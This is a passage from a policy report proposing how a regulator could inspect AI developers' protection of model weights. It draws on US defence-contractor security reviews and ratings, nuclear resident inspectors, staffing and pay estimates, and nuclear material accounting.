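| Our protection is adequate against foreign intelligence services. | Break in, and then argue about what "adequate" means. |

The first four statements are the most valuable. They are specific enough for an inspector to catch a lie within days, and an executive who had to sign them would want to see the evidence first. The fifth is worth including because it makes hiding a known theft riskier, but a developer with poor monitoring could sign it honestly after all its weights had been stolen. The last should be left out because an executive could sign it with little fear of contradiction, and the public might find it more reassuring than the other five.

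A yearly certificate would also go out of date quickly. The executive who signs it should have to amend it within, say, two weeks of the weights moving to a new data centre or a new group of employees getting access. That executive should be someone who can postpone a release, which at most developers means the chief executive. A head of security who thinks Alder needs another month of work can usually only recommend a delay.

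The False Claims Act would give such a certificate little force by itself. It covers claims for government money, and a developer that trains a model with private capital and sells it to the public makes no such claim. A federal contract could include promises about weights, but a developer could avoid the duty by turning down the contract. If a statute required developers to certify their security to a federal agency, an existing law on false statements would punish a deliberate, material lie with up to five years in prison. Executives of listed companies already face up to 20 years for wilfully certifying false financial reports.

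Fines on the company would have to be very large to have the same effect. Suppose proper protection costs $50 million a year and a false certificate has a 10 per cent chance of being discovered. The company would expect to save money by lying unless the fine exceeded $500 million, more than a hundred times what MORSECORP paid. If rewards and legal protection for whistleblowers raised the chance of discovery to 50 per cent, a fine of just over $100 million would be enough. The NISPOM already requires contractors to tell all their staff about government hotlines where they can report security problems without fear of reprisal. Developers could easily do the same.

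An executive who faced prison for every security weakness reported in a certificate would have good reason to make sure the self-inspection found none. The law should therefore reserve its harshest penalties for false statements, and give a developer that discloses a fault a fixed period to repair it.

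## The government security review and its rating

A DCSA security review compares what a contractor has certified about itself with what its staff do. Inspectors talk to employees, follow classified work through the company, and then give the facility one of five ratings. Almost every facility passes, which could mean that security is good or that the test is easy. Inspectors of AI companies could copy DCSA's method of following work with few changes, but they would need to take more care in copying the rating.

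### Notice and preparation

DCSA normally tells a company that a review is coming. In written answers to contractors' questions, DCSA (2021) said it may also arrive unannounced. DCSA's *Security Review* defines a short-notice review as one with 24 to 72 hours' warning, for facilities with "indicators", presumably signs of trouble.

The importance of advance notice depends on how fast a company can hide a problem. A contractor with a month's warning can update its software and tidy its records. With two days' warning it can still delete old accounts, but it can't teach 35 engineers to lock up properly. An AI developer could hide a problem even faster, by withdrawing 300 people's access to a model's weights an hour before the inspectors came and restoring it the next morning. An inspector of weights should therefore ask for the history of permission changes over several months, and look for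 a burst of changes just after the inspection was announced.

Companies can also work out their own score beforehand. DCSA publishes the spreadsheet its inspectors use, and its *Introduction to the Security Rating Score* (2024), slides for contractors, encourages them to fill in the spreadsheet as part of their self-inspection. Publishing the scoring method is fair to companies and probably improves their security, but it also shows them which improvements earn no points.

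### Interviews and the life of a document

An industrial security representative conducts the review, with information about the site from a specialist in classified computer systems and a counterintelligence agent. Interviews are the main method, because a company can have excellent written procedures that nobody follows. The representative phones employees who work elsewhere, and DCSA may postpone the final briefing if it can't reach enough of them to judge the site.

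The team and the company also discuss "approach vectors", the ways a foreign service might reach the company's people, networks or technology. These include phishing emails, job applications and visits by foreign delegations. The inspectors then check whether the company has done anything to counter those that apply.

Inspectors can follow classified work through the company using SIPOC, a method from business management that stands for suppliers, inputs, processes, outputs and customers. At the hypothetical radar company, the Army is the supplier and its secret specification is the input. The engineers' design work is the process, a classified report on the radar's range is the output, and an Army test centre is the customer. The inspector establishes who is responsible for the process and where it begins and ends, then asks the people at each handover what they do with the material. Following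 the report could reveal that an engineer leaves it on a desk for two hours every Thursday while waiting for a colleague to check it. An inspector working from a checklist might miss this and record only that the company owns an approved safe.

A DCSA briefing (2021) lists a classified computer system's plans, records and security controls among the things the team evaluates. The company's ordinary network gets much less attention. DCSA told contractors in 2021 that it would not, at that time, assess whether they met their contracts' requirements for systems holding controlled unclassified information. A similar limit in an AI inspection would be a serious mistake, because a thief could start from an engineer's ordinary laptop and work towards the weights.

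The company usually learns its rating some time after the inspectors leave, because the representative has to coordinate the rating within DCSA first. The representative then holds a formal exit briefing with the security officer, the senior management official and the insider threat official. The company receives a rating sheet and a letter to management. If it thinks the inspector missed something important, it can bring a challenge to the chief of the responsible DCSA field office.

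The company must then repair the faults. DCSA's scoring criteria call for repairs "in a timely manner" but don't specify a number of days. At the next review, inspectors check that earlier vulnerabilities are fully resolved. If a company can no longer protect classified information, DCSA can take action against its clearance without waiting for another review.

### Classes of fault

A vulnerability is a breach of the NISPOM that someone could exploit to get at classified information. DCSA separates vulnerabilities by how close they bring that information to being lost, and by whether the fault lies in one lapse or in the whole programme:

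| Finding | Meaning | Example at the radar company |
|---|---|---|
| Administrative finding | A breach that does not put classified information at risk | A visitor record lacks a signature |
| Serious vulnerability, isolated | Loss is possible because of a limited lapse | One engineer who left the project can still log in |
| Serious vulnerability, systemic | Loss is possible because of a wider failing in the programme | Nobody removes accounts when people leave projects |
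| Critical vulnerability | Loss has already happened or could happen at any moment | The secret report is on a server connected to the internet |
| Serious security issue | A serious or critical vulnerability that would threaten the facility's clearance if the company did not fix it | A foreign investor has gained control and the company has not dealt with it |

Inspectors can raise an administrative finding to a serious vulnerability if it suggests negligence or deliberate disregard of the rules. A small fault that DCSA has warned the company about several times is likely to become an isolated serious vulnerability. Many different small faults would probably count as a systemic serious vulnerability, because together they suggest that the company has no working security programme.

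These definitions would need one change for weights. An inspector tells a serious vulnerability from a critical one by judging whether a loss has happened or is about to, but an unprotected weights file looks the same whether or not anyone has copied it. If the access logs are complete and show no unauthorized access, "serious" is a reasonable label. If there are no logs, a regulator should treat the vulnerability as critical until the developer can show otherwise, which would give developers a strong reason to keep logs.

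### How the score works

DCSA has used a numerical score since 1 October 2024. The inspector first decides whether the facility is in general conformity, meaning the review found no critical or systemic vulnerabilities and no serious security issues. A facility that is starts with 100 points and can earn 60 more.

The extra points come from 20 criteria, five in each of four categories. Each criterion for NISPOM effectiveness or management support is worth five points. Each criterion for security awareness or security community, which covers cooperation with the government and other companies, is worth one. The inspector awards all of a criterion's points or none, and deducts nothing for unmet criteria. The effectiveness criteria include prompt reporting of violations, good self-inspections and continuous monitoring of threats and weaknesses.

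Isolated serious vulnerabilities can cap a facility's score. DCSA sorts facilities into three complexity tiers and allows more of these vulnerabilities at more complex sites. A site that stores nothing classified may have none, a site that stores classified material may have one, and a site that also runs classified computers may have two. A facility that exceeds its allowance can score at most 130 instead of 160. Scores of 100 to 130 are Satisfactory, 131 to 150 Commendable and 151 to 160 Superior.

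The radar company stores classified material and has a classified computer, so it is in the top tier. Suppose the inspectors find that nobody checked the computer's logs for six weeks while the administrator was on leave. They call this a serious, isolated vulnerability. They also find an unsigned visitor record, which is administrative. The company is in general conformity and within its allowance of two, so its ceiling stays at 160. Its points are as follows:

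| Category | Criteria met | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Starting score | – | 100 |
| NISPOM effectiveness | 4 of 5 | 20 |
| Management support | 3 of 5 | 15 |
| Security awareness | 4 of 5 | 4 |
| Security community | 2 of 5 | 2 |
| Total | | 141 |

The company is rated Commendable. The example in DCSA's slides has the same total. If the company had three isolated serious vulnerabilities instead of one, its ceiling would fall to 130 and its rating to Satisfactory, even if it met the same criteria.

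Suppose the inspectors learn that nobody had checked the logs since the computer was installed, because management never gave anyone the job. They might well call that fault systemic. The company would then be outside general conformity, and the 20 criteria would no longer matter. DCSA would agree a rating internally and assign the matching score, which is 90 for Satisfactory, 70 for Marginal or 50 for Unsatisfactory. The spreadsheet makes the addition consistent, but a person still makes the most important judgement, which is whether a fault is isolated or systemic. That judgement alone could lower the company's score by at least 51 points, far more than any criterion could.

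That score of 90 also reflects a change. In 2021 DCSA told contractors that a facility had to be in general conformity to be rated Satisfactory. A facility that is not in general conformity can now receive that rating too, and only its score distinguishes it from one that is.

Another odd result of the weighting is that a facility could fail all five criteria for NISPOM effectiveness, which cover how well it follows the manual, and still have enough points to be rated Commendable. If it met every other criterion, it would earn 35 points, for a total of 135. In practice, such a facility would probably have vulnerabilities that lowered its rating, and Defense Department policy sets separate minimum requirements for each rating. For AI model weights, a regulator would still be wise to make the most important controls compulsory for any rating above a pass, so that enthusiastic managers and good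 training could not make up for a missing limit on copying.

### Checking rules or looking for threats

DCSA has changed the purpose of its security reviews more than once. Under a points system in use around 2011, facilities started at 700, lost points for faults and gained them for "enhancements", meaning measures beyond what the manual required. At some sites an enhancement added 12 points and a serious finding subtracted 12, so a company could offset the penalty for a badly protected document by exceeding the requirements elsewhere.

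From about 2017 the agency tried a different approach because it had concluded that foreign services were stealing from cleared companies on an unprecedented scale. DCSA's *Risk-based Security Operations (RISO)* describes this approach, first piloted as "DCSA in Transition". Officials gave priority to the companies most at risk. Each company identified its most valuable assets and how they were already protected, and inspectors looked for weaknesses given the known threats. The company then wrote a security plan tailored to the results, which it and DCSA kept up to date. More than 300 companies working on critical technologies went through this kind of review.

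This method had an advantage over a checklist because spies choose what to steal by its value to them. If the radar company's best secret was its signal-processing software, an inspector could spend most of the visit on that and less on the visitor records. The method also required inspectors to make many more judgements of their own. In *NISPPAC Security Policy Updates*, Sims (2019) set out industry's concerns as its spokesperson on the committee that advises the government on the NISP. Field offices applied the method differently, and companies did not know what an acceptable security plan looked like. Companies also worried that DCSA would tell their government customers about weaknesses unrelated to the contract, and that inspectors would skip small companies without key technologies, which could leave weak points in the supply chain.

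In September 2021 DCSA returned to a method it called "compliance first". It abolished enhancements and stopped requiring companies to identify their assets on a large scale or write tailored plans. Inspectors no longer followed each critical asset from "cradle to grave", although they still considered how a company handled classified work throughout a contract. A weakness that broke no rule was now classed as an "observation" instead of a vulnerability.

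DCSA said the change brought its reviews into line with national and departmental policy. The change also made practical sense, because an inspector who finds a dangerous weakness that no rule forbids can recommend a repair but has little basis for demanding one. An AI regulator could avoid choosing between the two methods by making the outcome a legal duty, as Britain does for nuclear sites. If the law required a developer to stop the attackers in the design basis threat, any weakness those attackers could exploit would also be a breach.

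The 2021 method did not end the complaints about subjectivity. It had no numerical score, and a facility's overall rating was the lowest of its four category ratings. Some of the distinctions were very fine. Companies that asked what DCSA meant by a "culture of security" learned that to "implement" one was to put a standard of security in place, while to "embed" one was to make security part of the company's core values. Inspectors would probably struggle to tell these apart reliably after a few days of interviews.

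When a contractor asked how DCSA guarded against subjectivity, the agency replied that inspectors rely on training and evidence, write down their reasons and avoid bias, and that a quality programme monitors their consistency. It added that the same breach could be a vulnerability at one facility and an administrative finding at another, because circumstances differ. This is reasonable, since an unlocked door matters more if there is something sensitive behind it. But it also makes real inconsistency hard to detect, because any two offices that disagree can say their cases were different. DCSA could test for this by giving inspectors in several offices the same case file and comparing their ratings.

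DCSA next responded with the 2024 score. Sims's slides show that industry was already asking about a planned rating score in 2019. A working group that included industry helped design the score, and each of its 20 criteria came with guidance that defines terms and gives examples. DCSA said the changes were a response to industry's feedback, not to systemic errors. In the announcement, which ClearanceJobs printed in full, DCSA promised to "minimize subjectivity".

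The companies under inspection therefore helped to write the rating scheme. They know which criteria are unclear or pointless, so their help was probably useful, but they also benefit if the scheme is easy to satisfy. DCSA tested the scheme on data from 40 past reviews. If those were a random sample and 1 per cent of reviews find a facility outside general conformity, the sample had only about a one in three chance of including even one such case. The trial therefore probably could not show whether inspectors agreed about bad facilities, though it could have shown whether they agreed about good ones.

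The scoring method appears to have stayed the same in 2026, though the programme around it is changing. NISPPAC (2026) records that an official introduced "NISP 2.0" in March as a coming effort to modernise the programme. In August the Defense Department gave GAO a plan that includes new timelines for reviews based on risk, which would change when inspectors come more than how they score.

### Why 99 per cent of facilities pass

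About 99 per cent of cleared facilities are in general conformity, according to DCSA's *Security Review & Rating Process*. There are some 12,500 facilities, so about 125 are not. Satisfactory was the most common rating in 2021, when DCSA described it as equivalent to compliance with the manual.

Such a high pass rate is hard to interpret. If 1 per cent of facilities had a disqualifying fault and inspectors caught all of them, 99 per cent would pass. The pass rate would be the same if 10 per cent had such a fault and inspectors missed nine out of ten of them.

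Selection must be part of the explanation. The government examines a company before clearing it, and a company that loses its clearance drops out of the total. Many facilities also have few ways to fail. A small consultancy whose staff read classified material only at the Pentagon, for example, has none at its own office to leave unsecured. DCSA (2020) reported that 60 per cent of the facilities it served had no approval to keep classified material on site.

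The standard is also more forgiving than "general conformity" suggests. Isolated serious vulnerabilities don't count against a facility, so one with four separate faults that each endanger classified information could still be among the 99 per cent, unless the inspector decided that the faults formed a pattern. An inspector who has to work with the same company for years may be reluctant to find a pattern, although there is no direct evidence of how often this happens.

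The 99 per cent pass rate doesn't measure how often classified information leaks, because general conformity depends on what inspectors find during the review. A company that reported a spill in March and cleaned it up properly could pass in September, and its prompt report would even help it earn five points. This is a sensible way to encourage honesty, but it means that the pass rate can stay high despite many spills. Nearly 60 per cent of the 815 violations that DCSA documented in the 2025 financial year were data spills, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Identifies Shortfalls in DCSA Industrial Data Security Oversight*. Many of these roughly 480 cases seem to fit the definition of a critical vulnerability.

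Good security probably accounts for some of the 99 per cent too, since a company that depends on defence contracts has a strong reason to follow the manual. To find out how much, DCSA could send a second team, from another region and without notice, to 200 facilities that had recently passed. The ordinary reviews would look reliable if the team found two facilities outside general conformity, and lenient if it found 20. An AI regulator could run the same check more cheaply because it would have few developers to inspect, and it should start in the first year, before inspectors and developers settle into habits.

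### Following a weights file

The radar company's report passes through perhaps a dozen hands. A weights file passes through fewer hands but many more machines, and most of its movements are automatic. Suppose that the developer of Alder, the hypothetical Category I model, decides to sell access to it. An inspector could follow the weights from the cluster that trained them to the machines that answer customers:

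| Stage | What happens to the weights | What the inspector would ask to see |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The cluster saves a full copy every few hours in case of a crash | The list of saved copies, the deletion log and every account that can read the storage |
| Testing and adjustment | Researchers load a copy onto a second cluster | The second person's approval, and proof of what happened to the copy afterwards |
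| Compression | Engineers make a smaller version that is cheaper to run | The record linking the new file to the original, and the permissions on its folder |
| Transfer | The developer sends the smaller file to a rented data centre | Who holds the decryption key, and what the data centre's own staff can reach |
| Serving | Machines load the file into their chips' memory | The limit on outgoing traffic, the people who can log in to a running machine, and any files saved after a crash |
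| Retirement | Drives fail and a newer model replaces Alder | Records of wiped or destroyed drives, and the remaining backups |

Mistakes are most likely at handovers between teams. The training team may assume that the storage team deletes old copies, while the storage team keeps them in case the training team needs them. Neither would mention this in its written procedure, but an inspector would quickly discover it by asking both teams about the same copy.

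Some of the risks are technical and easy to overlook. Security software often recognises a file by its digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the contents. The compressed version of Alder has a different fingerprint from the original, so software set to detect the original would miss the compressed file, which is nearly as valuable and easier to steal. Some computers also save the contents of their memory when they crash, so that engineers can find the cause. On a serving machine, those contents might include part of the weights, and the saved file could end up in an ordinary error-report folder that many employees can open.

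Interviews would be as useful here as they are at a defence contractor. An inspector might ask an engineer on night duty to show what happens when a serving machine fails. If the second person who must approve access doesn't answer the phone, the engineer may use an emergency account that skips the approval. The developer probably needs such an account, because customers are waiting. The inspector would ask how often people use it, who reviews each use the next day, and whether the account could copy the weights as well as restart the machine.

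The inspector should choose which copy to follow, preferably at random, because a developer would naturally pick the one its best team looks after. Watching an engineer run the query that lists a folder's permissions would also be better than accepting a screenshot prepared in advance. Neither precaution requires the inspector to copy sensitive material such as network diagrams, which would make the inspector's laptop worth stealing.

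### Publishing a single rating

A regulator could publish a security rating for each AI developer. Even from a one-word rating, people would know that an inspector with a right of entry had checked the developer's security, and investors and legislators could recognize a fall from Commendable to Marginal as a warning.

A DCSA-style rating, however, would hide differences between developers with very different security problems. For example, two developers could both score 130. One has no serious vulnerabilities but meets only six of the five-point criteria and none of the others. The other meets all 20 criteria, but inspectors found three isolated faults that put its weights in danger, so the ceiling cut its score from 160. Both would be rated Satisfactory, although the first needs better management and the second needs urgent repairs. A third developer that failed the test of general conformity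 and received 90 would also be rated Satisfactory.

The public could also misunderstand what the rating measures, and a developer advertising its rating would be unlikely to correct them. DCSA rates how effectively a facility protects classified information under the manual, not the strongest attacker it could stop. If a regulator wrote its rules for weights to stop criminal gangs, roughly RAND's SL3, a developer could be rated Superior and still have little chance against a foreign intelligence service.

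The rating would be more informative if the regulator published these facts with it: the kind of attacker the rules are meant to stop, the date of the review, whether the developer was in general conformity, and how many serious faults remained unrepaired after the deadline. None of these facts would help a thief find weaknesses. The regulator should also mark a rating as out of date when the developer moves its weights to a new data centre or releases a model in a higher category.

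## How often inspectors come and how many are needed

A security rating becomes less reliable as it ages, and DCSA often relies on one for years. Defense Department policy sets a baseline of one review every 12 months for facilities that hold classified material or have an arrangement limiting foreign control, and one every 18 months for the rest. DCSA has too few people to keep to that schedule, and at its current pace it visits each facility once every 2.7 years on average. An AI regulator would have far fewer sites to cover. A few dozen inspectors could probably do the work, but people with the right skills would be hard to hire and keep.

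### Five years of reviews

For its April 2026 audit, GAO collected DCSA's records as well as holding the 12 focus groups, which took in 24 per cent of the regional workforce. The records cover five financial years:

| Year | Reviews completed | Spending | Industrial security staff | Of whom in the field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 49 | $109.4 million | 400 | 319 |
| 2022 | 2,775 | $103.7 million | 412 | 310 |
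| 2023 | 3,618 | $102.8 million | 394 | 294 |
| 2024 | 4,692 | $139.0 million | 403 | 293 |
| 2025 | 4,634 | $163.2 million | 479 | 329 |

During the pandemic, DCSA monitored companies remotely instead of reviewing them, which explains the first two rows. Between 2023 and 2025, its spending rose by 59 per cent, while its field staff grew by 12 per cent. Part of the money went on a new database, and 42 of the 76 people added in 2025 went to headquarters, partly to vet companies under a separate law. Reviews rose by 30 per cent in 2024 with one fewer person in the field, so DCSA can make more visits with the same staff, though the figures don't show whether the visits became shorter.

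After procedures, the largest categories among the 1,032 open vulnerabilities were training and briefings (204), decisions about who may have access (162), reporting to the government (137) and the security of computer systems (111). Another 187 fell into ten smaller categories. Companies seem to repair most faults fairly quickly once DCSA has found them, since 78 per cent of the open ones were no more than 90 days old. By the end of the year DCSA had closed 576 of the 815 security violations, after an average of 67 days. But a vulnerability's age is measured from the review, so it leaves out the time before inspectors found the fault, which can be years if the fault appeared soon after their previous visit.

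### Why the coverage figures differ

DCSA's director wrote in 2023 that the agency had the resources to oversee only 25 to 30 per cent of cleared industry. Other DCSA documents put its coverage at about a third or 40 per cent, and GAO says the agency carries out less than 40 per cent of required reviews. Most of these figures describe the same year but use different denominators. In 2023 DCSA was responsible for 12,519 facilities, and 9,611 of them were due for a review. It completed 3,618 reviews, which is 29 per cent of all facilities and 38 per cent of the reviews due.

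DCSA has improved since then, but if about as many reviews were due in 2025, it still completed only 48 per cent of them.

With 4,634 reviews a year for 12,500 facilities, DCSA visits each facility every 2.7 years on average, but some sites wait much longer than others. About a third of facilities should have a review every year. If DCSA visited all of those on time, it would have fewer than 500 reviews left for more than 8,000 others, enough to visit each about once in 18 years. DCSA doesn't follow the schedule that strictly. Its guidance treats three years without a review at a Secret-level facility as a key risk.

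If a fault is equally likely to appear at any time and only an inspector would find it, it stays hidden for half the interval between inspections on average. That is six months with yearly visits and 16 months with a visit every 2.7 years. A thief could copy Kimi K3's weights in 18 days even under a tight traffic cap, so visits at either interval are too infrequent to be the main way of catching faults in a developer's security. The developer's own monitoring has to catch them, and the inspector's job is to verify that the monitoring works.

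### Whether delay multiplies faults

DCSA officials told GAO that they find 1.5 to 2.5 times more vulnerabilities for every year a review is late, and that risk compounds over time. DCSA has not published the method behind these figures, and their meaning depends on what the agency compared.

If a company develops two faults a year and repairs none until an inspector comes, the inspector will find two after one year, four after two years and six after three. The count doubles in the second year and grows by a factor of 1.5 in the third, so steady accumulation would produce most of DCSA's range. If faults instead compounded at 2.5 times a year, two after the first year would become 31 after the fourth, compared with eight under steady accumulation.

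The comparison may also be unfair, because DCSA chooses which facilities wait and tends to put off the safer ones, which would make delay look less harmful than it is. If many of the late reviews took place just after the pandemic, when inspectors found neglected software updates, that would make delay look worse. DCSA was also asking for more staff, which gave it a reason to favour a high estimate. Still, the basic claim is plausible, and participants in 10 of the 12 focus groups said that long gaps increase risk. If the claim is right, yearly self-inspections are not clearing these faults as they should. DCSA could get a better estimate by randomly varying the intervals between reviews at a few hundred low-risk facilities.

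### Choosing which sites to visit

DCSA ranks facilities with a tool called Safeguard, which scores each one on 17 risk indicators. Field office chiefs then draw up a yearly plan, considering foreign ownership, the time since the last review and whether the company works on technology that foreign intelligence services want. A company that handles sensitive radar designs and has a foreign parent would come well ahead of a consultancy with neither.

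Regional staff have trouble seeing patterns in their own area. The Mid-Atlantic region, for example, has about 45 per cent of the facilities under foreign ownership, control or influence, so national trends may be of little use to it. Every two weeks staff get a spreadsheet that one participant described as "50 columns of gobbledygook". The database behind it is slow, often unavailable and lacks a back button. DCSA plans to spend about $163 million developing a replacement, with the last part due in the 2028 financial year. When GAO asked staff to choose between better software and more colleagues, people in 11 of the 12 groups chose more colleagues.

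DCSA set up the National Access Elsewhere Security Oversight Center (NAESOC) in 2019 to oversee facilities that keep nothing classified on the premises, so that regional inspectors could focus on complex sites. The centre has 58 civil servants and contractors for about 5,000 facilities, 40 per cent of the total, or about 86 facilities each. In 2024 DCSA also gave it the job of reviewing these sites remotely, without extra resources.

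Participants in all 12 focus groups criticised NAESOC. They described slow or standard replies to companies, too few experienced staff and poor security at the sites it oversees. One participant complained that every NAESOC facility the regional staff examined was "a mess", and another thought DCSA had "just moved around a problem instead of fixing the problem". Regional staff had reason to resent the centre, because they had to clean up these facilities before handing them back. But the centre's leaders agreed that it was understaffed, and said they could count alerts more easily than show any effect on security.

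Remote review makes sense for an office with no safe to inspect, because an inspector can interview staff by video and check training records from anywhere. But the centre's capacity is limited. It did 100 remote reviews in 2025, and at that rate it would need 50 years to cover its 5,000 facilities. A task force with eight people borrowed from the regions aimed to complete 800 to 1,200 in 2026, which would cut the cycle to four to six years.

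### How the Defense Department answered

In 2023 DCSA proposed three packages of extra staff to the department. The largest would have more than doubled the field force by adding 436 people: 230 industrial security representatives, 164 computer specialists, 25 field office chiefs and 17 team leaders. By September 2025 the department had adopted none of the packages. Officials said that DCSA had not supplied enough data or tied its request closely enough to policy requirements. DCSA publishes no method for its main estimate of harm, which makes its requests easy to turn down on those grounds.

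After the audit, the department agreed to all four of GAO's recommendations. In August 2026 it gave GAO a plan that included two steps it had already taken, merging two security organisations under one layer of management and moving existing DCSA staff into industrial security jobs. It also reported that an independent analysis had validated the remote centre's processes, and promised new performance measures for the centre by December. The plan for dealing with the staff shortage is due by the end of September 2027.

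The planned risk-based review timelines could send inspectors where the risk is highest, but they could also raise DCSA's reported coverage without any more visits. If every facility could go three years between reviews, about 4,170 reviews would fall due each year, and coverage would rise from 48 per cent to over 100 per cent. An AI regulator should therefore publish the number of visits and the average gap between them, as well as the share of its own target that it meets.

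### Inspectors who work at the site

The NRC stations some of its inspectors at nuclear plants, so oversight there doesn't depend only on periodic visits. Lochbaum (2014), in *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders*, traces these resident inspectors to a trial that began in 1974. The commission adopted the practice in 1977 and had 20 residents at plants in 1978. It expanded the programme quickly after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and by 1981 every operating site had at least one resident inspector. The NRC Office of the Inspector General (2014) counted about 148 residents at 67 facilities, or slightly more than two per facility.

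Resident inspectors watch maintenance and tests, walk through the plant, read the company's records of problems and respond to accidents. Workers can also bring them allegations. The inspectors publish their assessments every quarter, according to NRC's *Resident Inspector Program*. Their main advantage over a visiting team is that a company cannot tidy up before they arrive.

The closest parallel to guarding weights is at fuel plants with Category I material. NRC's *Fuel Cycle Resident Inspection Program* (2026) tells resident inspectors at these plants to spend at least 50 hours a year inspecting at night, at weekends or on holidays, and to avoid a predictable pattern. A plant with one resident may go without cover for at most ten working days in a row; the limit was six until 2025. Residents are generalists, and specialists from the regional office carry out detailed inspections of physical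 security. This arrangement depends on good support from the office, but in a 2014 survey that Lochbaum cites, only 52 per cent of residents felt they got timely, high-quality technical help with regulatory questions.

An inspector who works beside the same people for years may come to favor or resent them. NRC's *Oversight and Objectivity of Inspectors and Examiners at Licensee Facilities* defines objectivity as freedom from "both partiality and antagonism". Managers observe each inspector on site at least once a year where practicable, and record the inspector's objectivity in the annual performance review. Resident inspectors also spend at least a week each year inspecting elsewhere.

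The best-known precaution is a limit on how long a resident may stay at one site. The limit was seven years from 1997, although NRC Office of the Inspector General (2025) found that in 2024 the NRC had introduced a conflicting process that allowed exceptions. In September 2025 the commission raised the limit to ten years. Safford (2025), in *Staff Requirements*, attributes the change to continued difficulty in filling the posts. Commissioner Hanson (2025) had noted that the old limit forced residents to move house at least every seven years. The change may well help recruitment, but difficulty in filling posts is not evidence that inspectors stay impartial for longer.

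Shortages affect the other precautions as well. The NRC rated itself red for 2025 on giving resident inspectors experience at other sites and on completing its basic inspections. Aird (2026), in *Summary of Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Activites in Calendar Year 2025*, blames the government shutdown for both ratings and expects them to recover. Seven resident offices fell below 90 per cent of their planned staffing, though this was better than in earlier years.

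The NRC is now reducing inspection. Its *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* puts the cut in baseline inspection hours at 38 per cent and cites 25 years of improving performance as the reason. Resources for security inspection will fall further, by about 50 per cent, according to Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). Each operating plant keeps its two resident inspectors, but the law firm notes that newer types of reactor may not need them. The NRC can use decades of inspection findings to argue for particular cuts, but nobody has a comparable record for AI developers, so their regulator should start with frequent inspections and reduce them only after several years of results.

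Resident inspectors would suit developers well. They should work mainly at the offices where engineers control access to the weights, because a data centre has few staff and most of them never touch the models. A resident who happened to be there at night could see whether the night shift followed the two-person rule. Rotation would also be easier than at nuclear plants, because several leading developers have offices around San Francisco and an inspector could change companies every three years without moving. The regulator would have to forbid inspectors from sharing one developer's secrets with another.

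### An estimate for five developers

Suppose the regulator oversees five developers, which keep Category I weights at 20 data centres between them. Each inspector has 40 working weeks a year after leave and training. The numbers below are assumptions, chosen to be fairly generous:

| Work | Assumption | Staff needed |
|---|---|---|
| Resident inspectors | Two at each developer | 10 |
| Data-centre visits | Two a year at each centre, with four inspectors spending three weeks each, including preparation and the report | 12 |
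| Full yearly review of each developer | Six inspectors for eight weeks | 6 |
| Approval of major changes | 12 a year at each developer, taking four weeks of one person's time | 6 |
| Managers, lawyers and support staff | About one for every three people above | 11 |
| Total | | 45 |

The data-centre row, for example, comes from 20 × 2 × 4 × 3 = 480 weeks of work, divided by 40. The estimate excludes the people who would carry out mock attacks.

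The number of data centres is the least certain assumption. If there were 60, the team would need about 77 people. With the original 20, stationing two inspectors permanently at each would raise the total to about 99, only a fifth of DCSA's industrial security staff. At $500,000 a person, including overheads, the basic team of 45 would cost $22.5 million a year, or 14 per cent of what DCSA spent on industrial security in 2025.

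### Scarce skills and pay

About 15 of the 45 people must understand how a large computing cluster controls access, what a chip's memory can leak and how an engineer might get round the logs. These specialists are much harder to find than the rest. Adding ten more generalists could not make up for missing one specialist, because the generalists would also accept a wrong explanation.

The NRC has had a milder version of this problem with computer security at power plants. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission’s Cybersecurity Inspection Program* (2026) found 24 qualified inspectors for 55 plants. They averaged about three years' experience, and eight had less than a year. Regional inspectors also cover other subjects, such as electrical systems and fire protection. Each inspection takes two inspectors about 35 hours each on site, and from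 2026 plants are inspected every three years instead of every two. There are enough inspectors for that schedule, which requires only 19 inspections a year.

Judging security controls is harder for inspectors than making the visits. They recorded 339 deficiencies between January 2022 and September 2025, and some companies complained that many resulted from unclear guidance and inspectors' differing interpretations. During one inspection the auditors watched, inspectors and the company repeatedly discussed how to evaluate particular controls. The auditors considered the programme fundamentally robust, but recommended clearer guidance and regular refresher training.

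Each team also relies on hired experts. The contract provides for quarterly sessions in which these contractors would train inspectors, but the NRC had not requested them because of scheduling problems. According to Morgan Lewis, the commission has told its staff to assess whether they could take over the contractors' work by 2029. An AI regulator would have a further problem, because the best security consultancies may already have developers as clients. It could hire consultants for narrow technical questions, but its own employees should be able to recognize wrong answers.

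Pay is the main obstacle to hiring such employees. The NRC offers residents a retention incentive of 15 per cent of basic pay, according to a vacancy on USAJOBS, the government's recruitment site. Another USAJOBS notice lists one-off relocation payments of up to 50 per cent for some locations. These sums may persuade an engineer to live near a remote reactor, but they would do much less to attract someone a developer wants to hire, because ordinary federal salaries stop a little below $200,000 and developers can offer much higher salaries plus shares.

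Congress could let the regulator pay outside the normal scale. Giving 15 specialists an extra $400,000 each would cost $6 million a year, a tiny fraction of the cost of training a leading model. Higher pay would also make inspectors less tempted to go easy on a developer in the hope of a job there. For a year or two after inspectors leave, the regulator should still bar them from joining any company they have inspected, and pay them during that time so that the ban doesn't put off good applicants. Recruits from developers would have to sell their shares first.

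A few departures can badly weaken a small team, even a well-paid one. If five of its 15 specialists left, an AI regulator would lose a third of the people who can understand what developers tell it, whereas five field inspectors make up under 2 per cent of DCSA's field force. A replacement specialist might also wait eight months for a Top Secret clearance. The regulator should therefore hire a few more specialists than its timetable requires, and have at least two who know each developer's systems.

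## Accounting for nuclear material and for copies of weights

Inspectors are not always on site, so nuclear operators must also keep accounts. They record the plutonium or enriched uranium that arrives and leaves, and regularly compare the records with what is in the building. If plutonium is stolen, the building holds less than the records show, although measurement errors can hide the shortfall at a large plant. Copying model weights creates no shortfall, so an AI developer would instead have to account for the copies it has authorised, the keys that unlock them and the data leaving its network.

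### How the accounts balance

An operator organizes its site into one or more material balance areas, where staff can measure all the nuclear material that crosses the boundary and, when necessary, all the material inside. According to the IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook*, most sites form a single area for international reporting, while large plants may need several. Smaller areas are better for security because they narrow down where a loss happened.

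Each container has its own identity number, and staff record its contents, its location and every move. After measuring a container they can close it with a seal that shows whether anyone has opened it, which saves measuring it again. Periodically they stop work, clean out the equipment as far as they can and take a physical inventory. The difference between the records and this inventory is called material unaccounted for (MUF):

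MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

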